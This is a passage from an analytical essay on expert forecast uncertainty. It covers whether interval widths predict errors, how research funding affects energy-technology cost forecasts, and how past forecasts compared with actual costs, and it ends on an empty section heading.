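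Forecasts of annual growth should become much more certain during the year. Annual growth compares one whole year's output with the previous year's, so it is roughly a weighted sum of seven quarterly growth rates, with weights of ¼, ½, ¾, 1, ¾, ½ and ¼. The largest weight belongs to the first quarter of the year being forecast. By the fourth quarter, only the last rate is still unknown, and it has a weight of ¼. If the quarterly rates are independent, a forecaster's standard deviation at that point should be about 15 percent of what it was eight quarters ahead. In *An Investigation into the Uncertainty Revision Process of Professional Forecasters*, Clements, Rich and Tracy (2024) found strong evidence that forecasters do become more certain as the year goes on. But they don't become certain fast enough. For inflation one quarter ahead, Clements found that stated uncertainty was about two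 and a half times as large as the errors justified.

Experts are overprecise in some forecasts but not all. The evidence for overprecision is strongest when the outcome is far off and little of the relevant information has arrived, as is the case for most forecasts of research payoffs. A funder that knows how often an expert's past intervals missed the outcome at a given horizon can adjust the expert's next interval accordingly.

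### Testing whether width tracks error

An expert can be overprecise and still give wider intervals when the error is going to be larger. To find out, a funder needs a set of forecasts with known outcomes, and it compares the size of each error with the uncertainty the expert stated beforehand. One way to do this is to estimate

ln |error| = a + b × ln (stated standard deviation) + noise

If b is 1, a forecast with 50 percent more stated uncertainty has errors 50 percent larger on average. If b is 0, stated uncertainty does not predict the size of the error. General overconfidence affects a, not b, so an expert who halved every stated standard deviation would look much more overprecise but have the same b.

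The relationship between stated uncertainty and error is noisy, because even a very uncertain forecast is sometimes close to the truth. Suppose an expert's stated standard deviations are exactly right, and vary with a standard deviation half as large as their mean. If each error is normally distributed, the correlation between stated uncertainty and the size of the error will be only about 0.5, so a weak correlation does not show that an expert's widths are uninformative. Estimating b also takes many forecasts. If the logarithm of stated uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.5, 20 forecasts from this expert give an estimate of b with a standard error of about 0.5, which is barely small enough to distinguish b = 1 from b = 0.

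Comparing forecasters who answered the same survey shows whether the ones who claim to know more really do. A funder choosing between the experts who said 16 to 24 and 5 to 45 needs that comparison. Comparing one forecaster's answers over time shows whether the person becomes less certain when the economy becomes harder to predict. A funder that asks one expert about ten programmes needs a similar comparison to learn which of the ten forecasts are least reliable.

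### Economists' widths

In *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (Liberty Street Economics, 2024), Del Negro ran this test on individual answers to the American survey from 1982 to 2022. For output growth more than five quarters ahead, his estimates of b were small, and he could not rule out zero. For inflation at longer horizons, the estimates were mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, so a forecast with twice the stated uncertainty had errors perhaps 15 to 40 percent larger. At horizons of three quarters or less, b was close enough to 1 for both variables that he could not reject a one-for-one relationship. The results were similar when he left out the COVID period.

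Del Negro then separated the two comparisons. Among forecasters in the same survey, differences in stated uncertainty about output growth were unrelated to the size of their errors at long horizons. The relationship strengthened as the horizon shortened, but stayed somewhat below one-for-one. For individual forecasters over time, changes in stated uncertainty were unrelated to changes in the size of their errors at long horizons and matched them one-for-one at short ones. He concludes that forecasters cannot predict how uncertain the economy will become but have a good grasp of how uncertain it is now.

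Clements (2014), in *Forecast Uncertainty*, was more sceptical about economists' widths. Using the same American survey, he found little evidence that individual forecasters who stated more uncertainty made larger errors. His data end earlier than Del Negro's, and the two use different methods to convert forecasters' probabilities into standard deviations. These methods require assumptions about how probability is spread within each range, because the survey records only the total for the range. Del Negro reports that the choice of method greatly affects estimates of overconfidence, especially at long horizons.

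Results for Europe are mixed. Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, examined one-year-ahead forecasts from the European Central Bank's survey. Forecasters who stated more uncertainty were less accurate when judged on their whole set of probabilities, but not when judged on their single best guess. The first result may partly reflect the scoring method. Like the interval score, scores for whole distributions generally penalise width unless the outcome is far from the centre, so a forecaster with an equally good best guess but a wider distribution will usually score worse.

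The personal habits that Rich and Tracy found among the European forecasters could explain much of the weakness. Forecasters in the American survey have them too. Some forecasters' standard deviations for next year's output growth stayed below one percentage point for most of the period, while others' were often above two. Del Negro notes that these differences between people were larger than any change in the average over time. If such differences are only weakly related to the size of forecasters' errors, a funder learns almost nothing from one expert giving a wider interval than another.

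### Distance from the rest of the panel

A forecaster's distance from the others was a better warning sign of inaccuracy. After adjusting for how hard each period was to forecast, Rich and Tracy found that people who disagreed more with their fellow forecasters were less accurate on both measures.

Clements cites earlier research on the American survey in which the average forecast had considerably smaller errors than the typical individual forecast. If the average tends to be close to the truth, a forecaster far from the average tends to be far from the truth. This pattern would not hold on a panel whose members share the same mistake, where the outlier might be the only one who is right.

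In the divided audit panel, with medians of 10, 20 and 30 points, this evidence would make the funder somewhat more doubtful of the 10 and the 30 than of the 20. The funder still could not tell from it whether the panel as a whole faces a large error, because most of the variation in accuracy in the European survey came from the period rather than the person, and comparing people within one survey leaves out the variation between periods.

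### Cooke's experts and the weather

Most expert panels meet only once, so unlike economists who answer the same questions for years, they have no long record of forecasts to check. Roger Cooke's widely used method of expert elicitation addresses this with "seed" questions from the experts' own field. The analysts know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts do not. Each expert typically gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every seed question. The analysts score how well these percentiles match the outcomes and how narrow the distributions are, then give more weight to experts who do well on both.

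Cooke's database contains dozens of such panels, on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes. In these panels, experts with narrower distributions are commonly worse calibrated. If experts adjusted their widths correctly to how much they knew, narrow and wide intervals would have the same coverage, so the pattern suggests that narrowness is partly overprecision. The experts with narrower intervals may still make smaller errors but overestimate how much smaller. Each panel has only about ten seed questions, often in different units, so it is hard to test whether an expert's intervals are wider where that expert's errors are larger.

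Weather forecasting is the clearest case where spread does carry information. Forecasters run a model of the atmosphere dozens of times with slightly different starting conditions, because nobody can measure the present weather exactly. Sometimes the runs stay close together for a week, and sometimes tiny differences at the start lead to a storm in one run and sunshine in another. Forecasters call the set of runs an ensemble and use its spread to measure uncertainty. Errors tend to be larger when the spread is wider.

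Ensembles are still often too narrow because the runs share the model's faults. Weather services correct for this by comparing past spreads with past errors. In the test above, these ensembles have a positive b but the wrong a, and a forecaster with enough past cases can correct a. If b is zero, widening every interval can fix coverage, but it won't help identify the forecasts with the largest errors.

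### Why spread works better for weather

Weather forecasters can check their forecasts every day at thousands of places, while economists see only one figure for annual growth each year. Weather forecasters also get feedback within days, when they still remember the reasons for their forecasts.

But repetition and feedback can't be the whole explanation. The American survey has run for more than half a century and its forecasters see how the economy turns out, yet their stated uncertainty about output growth barely predicts their errors more than a year ahead. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* cites research in which neither telling people the right answers nor rewarding them with a score designed to encourage honesty improved their calibration. In the study's own experiment, 300 novices judged the probability that white blood cells in images were cancerous, and saw the correct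 answer after each of 100 images. Almost half of their answers were still 10 percent or lower, or 90 percent or higher, although they classified only about 70 percent of the images correctly.

One group's calibration improved after practice with an AI model that displayed cautious probabilities. These participants gave fewer extreme answers, but they did not become clearly better than the other groups at telling cancerous cells from healthy ones. They seem mostly to have become less sure of everything rather than to have learned which images were hard. Similarly, an expert on research programmes who has heard about overconfidence could widen every interval by half. Coverage would improve, but the funder would still not know which programmes were hardest to predict.

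The larger difference may be that a weather model calculates the spread from present conditions. Its runs diverge more when the atmosphere is unstable, regardless of the forecaster's judgment. An economist who states a standard deviation for growth two years ahead has no comparable procedure and can easily repeat a habitual figure. Late in the year, the economist has a closer equivalent, because the published data show how much of the annual total is still unknown. That would explain why economists' widths track their errors at short horizons. This is plausible but unproven, because weather forecasting differs from economics in all of these respects at once and nobody has separated their effects.

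It does give the funder a reason to ask the expert who said 5 to 45 where that range came from. If the expert ran the audit technique on eight models and saw gains between 5 and 45 points, the funder can inspect that evidence. A second programme with gains between 18 and 22 points is then probably safer to predict, provided that the eight models resemble the ones auditors will face. If the expert simply felt unsure, the economists' record at long horizons gives little reason to expect a larger error than for a programme with a narrower range.

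## Checking whether more funding narrows the interval

A funder that finds the forecast of 5 to 45 points too wide might offer the audit programme more money, hoping that a bigger effort would have a more predictable result. We can test this idea with the energy surveys, because most of their experts forecast the same technology's cost under several research budgets. The experts expected more money to make the technologies cheaper, but on average their intervals stayed about as wide relative to the median. They made these forecasts before anyone had done the research, so their intervals include doubt about what it would find, and doing the research could still reduce that doubt.

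### How the surveys varied the budget

Each expert made forecasts for several assumed levels of annual government spending on research, so a personal habit of stating wide or narrow ranges has little effect on the comparison between levels.

Nemet and colleagues sorted the budgets into low, medium and high. Low meant roughly current public spending, but the meaning of medium and high varied between surveys. In Harvard's surveys, the medium budget was the amount the expert recommended, and the high budget was ten times that. In most of FEEM's surveys, medium was 1.5 times current spending and high was twice current spending. An average effect of "high funding" therefore combines modest increases with much larger ones.

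The researchers did not know in advance whether more funding would narrow or widen an expert's range. More research might narrow it by solving problems that would otherwise leave the cost in doubt, or widen it because experts may find it hard to picture a future so far from the present.

### Nuclear power

In *The future costs of nuclear power using multiple expert elicitations*, Anadon, Nemet and Verdolini (2013) combined forecasts from 67 American and European experts. The experts estimated a reactor's construction cost per kilowatt of capacity, excluding interest. Harvard and FEEM asked 55 of them about four budgets: current spending, the level the expert recommended, half that level and ten times that level. Recommendations ranged from 1.5 to 20 times current spending, and the largest budget in the data was $80 billion a year. The other 12, from Carnegie Mellon's survey, considered only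 current spending.

The researchers estimated how the median cost varies with the budget:

ln(median cost) = constant − 0.084 × ln(annual budget) + effects of reactor type, employer and region

They describe this as a cost reduction of about 8 percent for each doubling of public spending. That is a slight overstatement. The coefficient means that a budget 1 percent larger goes with a cost 0.084 percent lower, and over a full doubling this comes to 1 − 2^(−0.084), or about 6 percent. A tenfold increase would lower the cost by about 18 percent. (The energy papers often read such coefficients directly as percentages. The percentages below are exact conversions, so some differ slightly from the published ones.)

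The equation implies diminishing returns. Raising the budget from $1 billion to $2 billion saves 6 percent, and saving the next 6 percent takes another $2 billion. When the researchers compared budget levels instead of dollar amounts, the experts' recommended budgets lowered the median cost by about 14 percent relative to the smaller budgets, and budgets ten times the recommended amount lowered it by about 22 percent in total.

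The p10 to p90 span averaged 58 percent of the median. The researchers ran seven versions of a regression to see whether this percentage changed with the budget, and found no clear effect in any of them.

An interval that stays at the same percentage of the median still narrows in dollars when the median falls. The average median was about $4,900 per kilowatt, and a typical interval spanned 58 percent of the median, or about $2,800. If a very large budget lowers the median by 22 percent and the percentage stays the same, the interval shrinks to about $2,200.

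### Solar power

Verdolini and colleagues found that more funding widened the relative range of experts' cost forecasts for solar panels. Their main analysis used 178 forecasts by 39 experts. Compared with the low budget, the high budget lowered the p10 by 31 percent, the p50 by 29 percent and the p90 by 25 percent. They conclude that uncertainty grows mainly because funding improves the best case more than the worst case.

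That is true in percentages but not in cents. The table applies their estimates to an expert whose low-budget forecast matches the average percentiles in the data.

| Cost in cents per kilowatt-hour | Low budget | High budget | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| p10 (best case) | 12 | 8.2 | 3.8 |
| p50 | 16 | 11.3 | 4.7 |
| p90 (worst case) | 22 | 16.5 | 5.5 |
| p90 − p10 | 10 | 8.3 | 1.7 |
| (p90 − p10) / p50 | 0.63 | 0.73 | |

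The worst case improves by more cents than the best case, so the interval narrows. The relative range goes up only because the median falls by a larger percentage than the width.

When the researchers analysed the relative range directly, it was 17 percent wider under medium budgets and 11 percent wider under high budgets than under low ones. They suggest that extra money pays for newer and riskier kinds of panel, whose costs are harder to predict. The highest budgets might widen the range less because they pay for so many approaches that at least one is likely to succeed, which improves the worst case.

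The size of this effect is uncertain. When Verdolini and colleagues used budgets in dollars instead of three levels, which left them with 25 experts, the relative range did not clearly change with funding. In the later study of five technologies, which reused most of the same solar forecasts, the relative range increased by 3 percent for medium budgets and 7 percent for high ones. This reverses the earlier order, so medium budgets may not widen the range most, and there may be no such pattern to explain.

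### Relative and absolute width

As with the solar interviews, a lower median can raise the relative range even if the expert is as unsure as before. If research takes 4 cents off every possible cost in the low-budget column of the table, the interval is still 10 cents wide, but the relative range rises from 0.63 to 0.83. If research instead takes a quarter off every possible cost, the relative range stays at 0.63 and the interval shrinks to 7.5 cents. Verdolini and colleagues found some evidence that the falling median matters, because part of the effect of funding on the relative range disappeared when they compared forecasts with the same median.

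The relative range is useful for comparing technologies, but a government that wants to know whether solar power will undercut electricity at 10 cents needs the interval in cents.

For a quantity that the funder wants to increase, the interval instead widens as the median rises if the relative range stays constant. For example, if a larger budget raises the median gain from the audit programme from 20 to 30 points and the relative range stays at 2, the interval widens from 40 to 60 points.

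### Five technologies together

When Nemet and colleagues pooled all five technologies, they estimated a coefficient for a high budget of 0.0027 (p-value 0.871) in the published paper and 0.0011 (p-value 0.947) in the preprint. The p-value is the probability of getting an estimate at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true effect were zero.

A high p-value alone doesn't show that the effect is small, because a study with very little data would also produce one. But the coefficient and the p-value together give a margin of error. If the estimate follows a bell curve, a p-value of 0.871 puts it about 0.16 standard errors from zero. Dividing the coefficient, 0.0027, by 0.16 gives a standard error of about 0.017, so an approximate 95 percent confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or 0.033. A high budget could therefore make the relative range anything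 from 3.0 percent narrower to 3.6 percent wider. The preprint's figures give almost the same result, about 3 percent either way. The researchers don't report these intervals, which are calculated here from the published numbers.

So the average effect across these forecasts is probably very small, especially compared with the 33 percent for in-person interviews. But the effect differs between technologies. The confidence intervals below come from the same arithmetic.

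| Technology | Forecasts | Relative range under a high budget | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 322 | 1% narrower | 4% narrower to 3% wider |
| Solar power | 162 | 7% wider | 3% to 12% wider |
| Biofuels | 110 | 13% narrower | 2% to 23% narrower |
| Electricity from biomass | 66 | 5% wider | 0.4% to 10% wider |
| Carbon capture | 18 | 15% wider | 23% narrower to 71% wider |
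| All five | 678 | 0.3% wider | 3% narrower to 4% wider |

For nuclear power, the effect seems to be close to zero. Solar power and biofuels show effects in opposite directions, which cancel in the pool. Averaging the five coefficients, weighted by number of forecasts, gives a change of about −0.1 percent. A different mix of technologies could have produced a clear increase or decrease.

The result for electricity from biomass is weaker than it looks, because the preprint reported a smaller effect that could easily have been due to chance. For carbon capture, 18 forecasts are too few to support a conclusion. The nuclear result does not independently confirm the 2013 study, because the two studies used mostly the same forecasts.

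The preprint's abstract reports that research spending has no effect on experts' confidence, while the published abstract states that spending "can increase uncertainty rather than resolve it". The estimates hardly changed between the two versions. The published wording fits solar power, but as a general rule it would be wrong about biofuels.

### Best cases, worst cases and rules of thumb

More funding lowered best-case costs for every technology except carbon capture, where the estimate was too imprecise to tell. The size of these reductions is more informative than their direction. According to the supplement to the preprint, Nemet and colleagues "ensured" during data cleaning that a larger budget was never paired with higher costs at any point in an expert's distribution. If they had to change or drop answers to do this, they partly determined the direction in advance.

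The preprint also has separate estimates for the p90. It labels all these cost estimates as effects on the logarithm of cost, but their sizes make much more sense as dollars per kilowatt-hour. If they were logarithms, the solar p90 would have fallen by a larger percentage than the p10, and the relative range would have narrowed instead of widening. In dollars, the estimates suggest that high budgets narrowed the interval for all five technologies, by about 1 cent for solar power, nuclear power and electricity from biomass, and by about 2 cents for biofuels and carbon capture.

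On the same reading, high budgets lowered the p90 for biofuels by 2.6 cents and the p10 by only 0.5. This fits the researchers' suggestion that biofuel experts had particular technical bottlenecks in mind. If more money makes it likely that someone will remove a bottleneck, the worst case improves a lot while the best case, in which the bottleneck is removed anyway, barely changes.

Some experts may also have used a shortcut. An expert who thinks a bigger budget will help could take a fifth off all three numbers, which leaves the relative range unchanged. Verdolini and colleagues suspected that experts pictured good and bad funding scenarios rather than thinking closely about the exact sums. If many experts adjusted their answers this way, a funder can learn little from the flat result for nuclear power about how they think research affects uncertainty.

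### Differences between research teams

The assumed budget often mattered less than which team ran the survey. American nuclear experts gave medians about a fifth lower than European ones, a difference almost as large as the effect of the highest budgets. Harvard and Carnegie Mellon surveyed the Americans and FEEM surveyed the Europeans, so the gap could reflect how the teams asked their questions as well as where the experts lived. Anadon and colleagues think recent experience played a part, since European companies had built more plants in the preceding years and those plants had cost far more than planned.

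For solar power, experts who answered in person gave medians about half as high as those who answered online, whereas the high budget lowered medians by 29 percent. Here, too, the effect of the method of asking is hard to separate from the effect of the team that used it.

The differences remained after seventeen of the Harvard and FEEM nuclear experts met to explain their answers to each other. Only a few changed their estimates, and only slightly. Funders relying on different teams' surveys could therefore rank technologies differently. This evidence supports the advice in *Too Early to Pick Winners* to back more than one approach.

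Diminishing returns are another reason to spread the money. Solar experts said that a very large budget would run into a shortage of trained scientists and engineers, and that laboratory research could not solve some of the remaining problems, such as congested power grids. Once a programme has the budget its experts recommend, the next million dollars may do more good in a different programme.

### Improving a technology and learning about it

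Public research can improve a technology, and it can also produce information that helps governments decide what to fund next. Nemet and colleagues argue from their results that experts expect the improvement but not the information. They see much stronger evidence that research will make these technologies better by 2030 than that it will clarify, before then, which ones are most promising.

The evidence for improvement is good, apart from the reservation about data cleaning. The conclusion about information does not follow, because the surveys did not measure what people would know after the research.

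Suppose a technology costs 100 today and will still cost 100 in 2030 if nobody funds research on it. A research project has a 50 percent chance of halving the cost and otherwise achieves nothing. Without the project, the expert forecasts a cost of 100 with no uncertainty. With it, the forecast is an even chance of 50 or 100, so the p10 is 50 and the p90 is 100. Funding has increased the width of the interval from 0 to 50. But when the project ends, everyone knows whether it worked, and the cost is again certain.

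Other projects can produce quite different patterns:

| What the project does | Forecast without funding | Forecast today, with funding | Forecast after the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 50% chance of halving the cost | 100 | 50 or 100 | Certain |
| The same, but nobody can tell if it worked until 2030 | 100 | 50 or 100 | 50 or 100 |
| Finds out which of two possible costs is correct | 50 or 100 | 50 or 100 | Certain |
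| Removes a bottleneck for certain | 50 or 100 | 50 | 50 |

The surveys collected only the data in the two middle columns. The projects in the top two rows look identical there, although only one settles the question early. In the third row, funding has no effect on today's forecast because the project only measures something and doesn't change the cost. An expert who doesn't know the answer today has to give the same interval with or without the project, even if the project is certain to find the answer. Experts could therefore learn a great deal from nuclear power research despite the flat result.

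A larger budget can also narrow the interval without anyone learning more. In the bottom row, the interval narrows because the project fixes the problem regardless of what would have happened otherwise. Biofuels may be an example.

The variance of today's forecast has two parts:

variance today = expected variance after the results + variance of the means that the results could lead to

In the original example, today's mean is 75 and the standard deviation is 25, so the variance is 625. After the project ends, no variance is left and the mean has moved to either 50 or 100, so the equation becomes 625 = 0 + 625. If nobody can tell whether the project worked, it becomes 625 = 625 + 0. The last term measures how much is learned, but we can estimate only the total from an expert's p10 and p90.

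The researchers' conclusion is right in the narrower sense that a government that has to choose a technology today cannot make its forecasts much more certain just by promising to spend more. Nemet and colleagues recommend that governments plan around the uncertainty and value research partly for the options it creates. But an option to choose later is worth more than choosing now only if the government learns something in the meantime.

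Suppose a rival technology costs 80. If the government has to commit before the project's results arrive, the new technology has an expected cost of 75 and saves 5 on average. If the government can wait, it will pay 50 half the time and buy the rival for 80 otherwise, for an average cost of 65 and a saving of 15. A project certain to cut the cost to 75 would have an interval of zero width but save only 5. The project with the wide interval is therefore more valuable, provided its results arrive before the government has to commit.

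### What would measure learning

The most direct test would be to ask the same experts the same question about the same year, before and after the research. None of the three energy studies has such data. The test would also need a comparison group of technologies that received little money, because intervals would probably narrow even without new research. Forecasters tend to become more certain as the target date approaches, as economists do over the course of a year. Ideally, a funder would choose at random among equally good proposals, so that the funded technologies were not simply the ones already closest to an answer.

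The solar data allow only a rough check, because different teams surveyed different experts between 2007 and 2011. When Verdolini and colleagues used budgets in dollars, they found relative ranges about 14 percent narrower for each later year, but their main analysis showed no clear trend. Panel prices were falling fast in those years, so experts may have learned from the market rather than from research. The teams' surveys also differed in many ways besides their dates.

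Narrower intervals in a repeated survey could mean that experts have learned something, or only that they have grown more confident. If they have learned, their central estimates should also have moved. For a forecaster who updates correctly, the average fall in variance equals the average squared movement of the mean. In the example, the mean moves by 25 in one direction or the other, and the variance falls by 25², or 625. If intervals shrink a lot while the means hardly move, the experts have become more certain than their evidence justifies.

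A funder that cannot wait for a second survey could ask experts how much they expect more research to narrow their forecasts. Nemet and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which Zickfeld and colleagues asked climate experts how much uncertainty about future warming would shrink with more research. For the audit programme, the funder could ask the expert who said 5 to 45 what results the first year might produce, how likely each one is, and what the forecast would be after each. If the expert would say 5 to 15 after a failed trial and 30 to 45 after a successful one, funding the first year would narrow the interval by more than half. If the forecast would be 5 to 45 either way, the trial would not help the funder decide whether to continue.

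## Comparing technology cost forecasts with what happened

Researchers have since compared some experts' forecasts of energy costs with actual costs. Most costs fell faster than the experts expected, and some fell below the experts' intervals. Statistical models that extrapolate past trends were also too pessimistic, but their intervals contained the actual cost more often. Forecasters can set the width of such an interval by measuring how far similar forecasts missed in the past. A funder could use the same method to check an expert's interval, but only for a technology with a long enough cost record.

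### Experts and models on six technologies

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon, 2021) compares experts with four statistical models on six energy technologies for which the researchers had both expert forecasts and observed costs. Some of the models assume that costs fall by a fixed percentage each year, a generalised form of Moore's law. Others use Wright's law, under which costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The researchers made forecasts from various past years and compared them with costs in 2019.

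According to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from the Italian climate research centre CMCC, the forecasts looked at most ten years ahead. The researchers checked whether the 5th-to-95th percentile range contained the 2019 cost, which should happen nine times out of ten. The models' ranges contained it much more often than the experts' ranges. The models' medians were also closer to the average observed cost for five of the six technologies. But the medians were higher than the actual cost for five of the six.

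Meng and colleagues attribute the shared error to changes across the whole energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces, so the six results are not independent. If the hits and misses had a correlation of 0.5, the six results would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Meng and colleagues warn against concluding that models are generally better than experts, because they could compare only a few technologies and some of the experts' ranges contained the outcome.

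They also compared expert and model forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies. The experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models', which, given the experts' record for 2019, is more likely due to overprecision than to better information. The models forecast lower costs than the experts for modular technologies, which consist of many small standard units, and higher costs for less modular ones.

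### Wind power after five years

The clearest case is a 2015 survey of 163 wind power experts. Wiser, Jenni and colleagues (2016), in *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs*, asked for a p10, a p50 and a p90 for the cost of electricity from a typical future project. The median expert's p50 was a fall of 24 to 30 percent between 2014 and 2030, depending on whether the turbines were on land, fixed to the seabed or floating. The median expert saw only a 10 percent chance that costs would fall by more than about 40 percent.

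Five years later, *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compared these forecasts with published estimates of actual costs. By 2019, onshore costs had fallen by 28 to 36 percent and offshore costs by 28 to 49 percent. In five years, costs had fallen at least about as much as the median expert expected them to fall in sixteen. They were far below even the median expert's p10 for 2019.

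Some of the gap came from things the survey had told experts to ignore, such as cheaper steel and lower interest rates, but these explain only about 5 percent of the cost of onshore wind. Wiser and colleagues think experts also underestimated how much auctions would push developers to cut prices, and how fast turbines would grow. Experts had correctly expected larger turbines to save the most. But by 2019, less than a third of the way to 2030, turbine capacity had already grown by 44 to 48 percent of the amount experts had expected by 2030.

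Extrapolating past cost trends would not have helped much. Onshore wind costs fell by 35 to 46 percent for each doubling of cumulative capacity, two to four times the long-term rate, so a forecast based on the long-term rate would have been about as wrong as the median expert. Some studies showed offshore costs rising between 2000 and 2014, and a model fitted to those years would probably have forecast further increases, whereas the experts predicted that costs would start to fall. Quartz reported in 2021 that offshore costs had fallen much faster than any of the 2014 forecasts in one comparison.

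This is consistent with the models' better record in the study of six technologies, because a model's range can be wide enough to contain the outcome even when its central forecast is as wrong as an expert's.

The wind survey is also a small test of whether wider intervals go with larger errors. The more accurate experts had stated a larger gap between their p10 and p50, the opposite of what we would expect if wide intervals signalled large errors. However, all the outcomes come from one period of steep cost declines, which favoured anyone whose range reached far down. The same experts might have done worst if costs had risen.

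In 2015, about 80 percent of respondents accepted a default figure for current costs, which may have anchored their forecasts. In a new survey in 2020, the researchers required all 140 experts to supply their own figure. These experts expected future costs to be about half what the 2015 respondents had forecast. Their p50 forecast was that costs would fall 37 to 49 percent from 2019 to 2050, and their p10 forecast was a fall of 54 to 64 percent. Wiser and colleagues warn that even this range may be too narrow. The experts also forecast costs for 2025, and researchers can already check those forecasts.

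A planner can learn more from a range, even one that is too narrow, than from a single number. Berkeley Lab, which led both surveys, notes in *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) that all but a couple of the other recent forecasts of wind costs gave no range.

### Factors outside the technology

Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, describe seven solar experts who had forecast costs for 2030. By 2019, actual prices had already fallen below their forecast distributions. Nobody can score these forecasts until 2030, but prices would have to rise again for them to come true.

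The researchers suggest that this is because people who know a technology well may not think systematically about factors outside the laboratory. A specialist in solar cells can judge how efficient the cells might become, but may know much less about subsidies, manufacturing or public demand. Savage and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid elicitation, in which technical experts and experts on policy and technology adoption take turns revising the forecast. In a pilot study, forecasters who were briefed on policy, economic and social factors gave wider intervals than those who received no help. Like the wider ranges from in-person interviews, this is evidence of lower confidence but doesn't show that the forecasters were better calibrated.

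The wind and solar forecasts that missed were all too pessimistic, and some forecasts may still be. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025), a dataset for energy modellers, cites recent studies in which many projections remained too pessimistic, especially for solar power and batteries. However, these projections are inputs to energy models, not percentiles estimated by experts.

A funder should not make every forecast more optimistic, because some forecasts have already been too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three, according to a review cited in *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015). That paper also offers a way to set the width of an uncertainty interval without relying on how confident an expert feels.

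### Deriving the width from past errors

Farmer and Lafond treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + shock

The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in the logarithm of cost, so a drift of −0.10 means that the cost falls by about 10 percent a year. The shocks average zero and have a standard deviation of K. Each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock has a lasting effect. If a factory breakthrough makes this year's panels unexpectedly cheap, next year's forecast starts from the lower price.

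A forecaster with data on m past yearly changes in log cost uses their average to estimate μ and their standard deviation to estimate K. To forecast the log cost τ years ahead, the forecaster adds τ times the average change to the latest log cost.

New shocks are one source of error. Each has a variance of K², and if they are independent, their variances add up to τK² over τ years. The forecaster also has the drift slightly wrong, because an average of m changes has a variance of K²/m. This mistake repeats every year, so after τ years it is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. Adding the two gives

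variance of the forecast error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

New shocks cause most of the error at short horizons. Uncertainty about the trend contributes as much as new shocks do when the horizon is as long as the data record (τ = m), and more at longer horizons. For a forecast ten years ahead, the term in brackets is 30 with five past changes and 13 with 33 past changes, so the standard deviation is about 1.5 times as large with the shorter record.

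The forecaster also has to estimate K, which increases the expected squared error, measured in units of the estimated K², by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of past changes. The factor is only 1.07 for 33 past changes, but it is 2 for five, 3 for four, and not finite for three.

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested this by hindcasting, or forecasting from past dates using only the data available then. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Each forecast used the five most recent yearly changes in cost. They forecast up to 20 years ahead from every possible starting year, which gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with outcomes.

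No single record was long enough for a good test. To combine the records, the researchers divided each error by the estimate of K for that technology. This put errors for a volatile product, such as computer memory, on the same scale as errors for a chemical whose price hardly changes from year to year.

The errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, so typical errors were about 40 percent larger. This is probably because yearly changes are not independent. One year of unusually fast progress tends to follow another, so the shocks cancel out less and the total error is larger.

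The researchers therefore let part of each shock carry over into the following year:

yearly change = μ + new shock + θ × last year's shock

With θ = 0.63, the model matched the errors well at nearly all horizons. Forecasts from neighbouring years share much of their data, so they are not independent. The researchers allowed for this by simulating thousands of datasets with the same structure, and the real errors were consistent with the simulated ones.

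The fit is less impressive because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to match these same errors. When they estimated θ separately for each technology, the average was about 0.25, and intervals based on that value were too narrow. The higher value may partly make up for other faults in the model, such as its assumption that trends stay constant. Still, one value of θ was enough to fit the errors at twenty different horizons.

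They also found that technologies with faster-falling costs had larger shocks. On average, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of decline. K would be about 0.10 for a technology whose costs fall 10 percent a year, and about 0.32 for one whose costs fall 40 percent. So an expert who forecasts very rapid progress should usually give a wider interval than one who forecasts slow progress.

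### An interval for solar panels

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to the price of solar panels, which was $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. The 33 past yearly price changes had a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15.

For 2030, 17 years ahead, the forecast log change is 17 × −0.10, or −1.7. This puts the median price at 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. If shocks are independent, the standard deviation of the error is

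0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) = 0.76

Letting shocks carry over, with θ = 0.63, raises the standard deviation of the forecast error in the natural log of the price to 1.03. With an error of one standard deviation, the actual price is then either 2.8 times the forecast or the forecast divided by 2.8.

Farmer and Lafond report a 5 percent probability that the price in 2030 will be at least as high as in 2013, which matches a calculation from the paper's own figures. The log price would have to end up 1.7 above the forecast. That is 1.65 standard deviations, which has a probability of 5 percent under a normal distribution. If the shocks were independent, the probability would be only 1.3 percent.

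The table uses the same numbers to calculate 80 percent intervals at several horizons, in 2013 dollars per watt.

| Years ahead | Median | p10 to p90 | Relative range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.74 | 0.61 to 0.90 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.27 to 0.91 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.77 | 2.1 |
| 17 | 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.56 | 3.5 |

The relative range keeps growing, although the interval in dollars is narrower after 17 years than after 10.

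A relative range of 3.5 is about four times the average of 0.87 that Nemet and colleagues found in experts' forecasts for 2030. The comparison is not quite fair, because most of those experts forecast the full cost of electricity, and panels are only one part of that cost for solar power. Installation and other costs have fallen more slowly, so the full cost should have a narrower relative range. But Farmer and Lafond also say that individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity seem tight compared with their own.

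### Limits of the cost record

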